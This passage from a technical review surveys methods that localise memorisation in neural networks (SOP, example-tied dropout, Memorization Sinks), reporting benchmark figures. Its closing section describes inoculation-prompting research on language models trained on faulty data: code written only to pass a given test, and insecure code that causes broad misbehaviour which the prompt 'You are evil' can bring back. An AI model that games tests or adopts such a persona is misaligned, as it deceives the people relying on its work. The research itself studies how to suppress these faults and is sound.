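| 20% | 86.3 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 51.4 | 74.7 |
| 40% | 82.7 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 45.2 | 70.1 |
| 60% | 76.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 36.3 | 60.3 |
| 80% | 59.3 | 73.9 | 68.3 | 20.2 | 30.2 |

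With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, training accuracy against the observed labels levelled off near 80% when 20% of the labels were wrong and near 60% when 40% were wrong. The network had fitted the correct labels, and the corrections had absorbed the wrong ones. On Clothing1M, which has naturally occurring label errors, SOP reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training.

SOP works best when errors are sparse. It did worse than early-learning regularisation on CIFAR-10 with 80% wrong labels. On CIFAR-10H, where 64.6% of labels are wrong, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured 59.2% accuracy for SOP and 66.8% for TRAM++, but SOP did better on CIFAR-10N, with 87.9% against 83.9%. When they trained a network with TRAM++ and then fine-tuned it with SOP, it beat either method alone, reaching 70.9% on CIFAR-10H and 88.5% on CIFAR-10N. Their SOP figures are three to eight points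 higher than those of Wang and colleagues on the same datasets, possibly because they trained for 120 epochs instead of 90.

SOP hardly slows training, but it needs a lot of memory on large datasets. On CIFAR-10 it took 1.0 hours, against 0.9 for ordinary training and 5.4 for DivideMix. Its corrections need 500,000 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 5 million for CIFAR-100, but would need about 1.28 billion for ImageNet, roughly fifty times the number of parameters in the ResNet-50 being trained. A random identifier of 30 numbers per example needs no trainable parameters of its own, and the PI head does not grow with the dataset.

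### Neurons reserved for memorisation

A network can also set aside some of its own neurons for memorisation. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) first looked for where an ordinary network stores wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. For a sample of training images, they switched off the most important neurons (whole channels, in convolutional layers) one at a time until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The important neurons were scattered over many layers, so removing or resetting the last few layers would not erase the memorised labels.

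Their method, example-tied dropout, fixes in advance where memorisation should go:

1. In each layer, keep a share of the neurons active for every example.
2. Assign each training example a small, fixed subset of the remaining neurons, and switch these on only when that example is in the batch.
3. After training, switch off all the neurons from step 2.

Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9 in this way on three image datasets with 10% uniform label noise. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The last column gives an estimate of how often the final network would match a wrong label by coincidence, calculated as its test error divided by nine, the number of incorrect classes.

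| Dataset | Test accuracy, reserved neurons on | Test accuracy, off | Correct training labels predicted, off | Wrong training labels predicted, on | Wrong training labels predicted, off | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 82.7% | 90.8% | 99.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SVHN | 89.5% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

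Switching off the reserved neurons removed nearly all the memorised wrong labels, leaving the network to match them at close to the chance rate. Ordinary dropout and a sparse network with a comparable share of active neurons still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10. The improvement in test accuracy is modest, and Maini and colleagues measured it against the same network with its reserved neurons on. A network stopped early might have done equally well.

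The network also lost over 9% of the correct labels on CIFAR-10. Most of the affected examples that Maini and colleagues inspected were mislabelled in the original dataset, ambiguous or unusual. The reserved neurons therefore hold whatever is hard for the shared neurons to learn, including the rare subtypes that Feldman and Zhang found useful to memorise.

The balance between keeping correct labels and discarding wrong ones depends on the shared capacity. With 20% of the neurons reserved for each example, Maini and colleagues raised the share of always-active neurons from 10% to 60%. The share of correct training labels the network kept rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, but the share of wrong labels it kept also rose, from 2.8% to 6.9%. Enlarging TRAM's feature extractor similarly weakened the shortcut.

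### Memorization Sinks in language models

Language models memorise passages that occur many times in their training text, which can expose private or copyrighted material. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) adapts example-tied dropout to this problem. Unlike a wrong label, a repeated passage is usually good text, so the aim is for the model to learn from it without being able to recite it.

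They first tried a stricter separation, in which repeated passages could change only the reserved neurons and all other text only the general ones. But the general neurons learned less, because they missed the useful content of the repeated passages. Removing the reserved neurons also made predictions on new text worse, increasingly so as training went on, because the general neurons had adapted to the reserved neurons' output during training.

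In Memorization Sinks, 70% of the hidden neurons in each feed-forward layer of a Transformer are general neurons, which are always active and so train on every passage. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each passage has an identifier that determines which 30% of the pool is active, so repetitions of a passage use the same sinks. The whole pool is switched off after training.

In the first test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with about 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple short stories. They repeated 100 stories 128 times each and included 20,000 others once. Ordinary training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero. When they trained with sinks and then removed them, the loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised those stories. The loss on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training,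 and lower than when they left the repeated stories out of training.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens of mostly general text, with some repeated TinyStories. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap and left the loss on unseen stories comparable to that after ordinary training. A substantial part of the memorisation therefore remained in the general neurons. These models are small by current standards, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a deliberate attempt to extract the repeated stories would succeed.

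The method requires consistent identifiers. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. The method also reduced general ability more in smaller models.

### What makes a network use the reserved place

In all four methods, the shared weights could in principle store the memorised material too. Two things work against this. The first is interference from other examples. Maini and colleagues compared the average gradients of correct and mislabelled examples in an ordinary ResNet-9. While the network was fitting the wrong labels, the two averages pointed in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer. Correct labels therefore largely undo the changes that wrong labels make to the shared weights.

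A reserved place avoids most of this interference. In SOP, no other example can change an image's u and v. Unrelated random identifiers interfere little. Example-tied dropout and Memorization Sinks have far fewer neurons than examples, so examples share reserved neurons and are only partly protected. When Ghosal and colleagues let each passage activate 70% of the pool instead of 30%, the separation broke down. They also tracked one story that the model saw every 40 steps. The model repeatedly learned and forgot the story under ordinary training, and these swings were smaller with sinks.

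Interference may also explain why sinks removed only part of the memorised text, while example-tied dropout removed nearly all the wrong labels. A wrong label conflicts with what the shared weights learn from other examples, but a repeated story is consistent with it, so training on other stories does less to undo the change the repeated story made to those weights. In a related test, Ghosal and colleagues found that memorised random token strings were easier to remove from ordinary models after training than memorised natural stories.

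The second factor is how fast the reserved place can learn compared with the shared weights. In SOP, α and γ set this directly. With identifiers, it depends on the sizes of the PI head and the feature extractor, and with reserved neurons, it depends on how many neurons are shared. All of these methods can also absorb rare correct labels, because neither factor depends on whether a label is correct.

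### Training-only text

For a language model, the extra input can simply be text. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) uses training data that demonstrate a fault, such as code written only to pass one given test. It adds a request for the fault to the training prompts and leaves it out at test time. The instruction then accounts for the faulty answer, much as an annotator's identity accounts for a wrong label. The paper recommends choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the fault in the model before training. This may work because, by the gradient argument, a model that already gives the faulty answer when asked has a small residual and so changes little.

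A second paper from the same month, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), tested how reliably the fault is limited to conversations that include the instruction. The models had trained on insecure code, which can make a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations. During training, a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) told them they were malicious and evil. They did not show the wider misbehaviour without a system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect.

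The models had therefore learned the behaviour and tied it to a loosely related set of prompts. TRAM and Pi-DUAL discard the part of the network that receives the extra input, and example-tied dropout switches off its reserved neurons. With a prompt, there is no comparable part to remove, because the same weights process every instruction.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that using the prompt more selectively narrows the range of instructions that bring the fault back and better preserves the behaviour that training should teach. Only examples that contain the fault receive the fixed instruction. Clean examples receive, in roughly equal shares, neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour, or a direct instruction not to show the fault. Like the near-optimal input for image labels, this method requires knowing in advance which examples are faulty.
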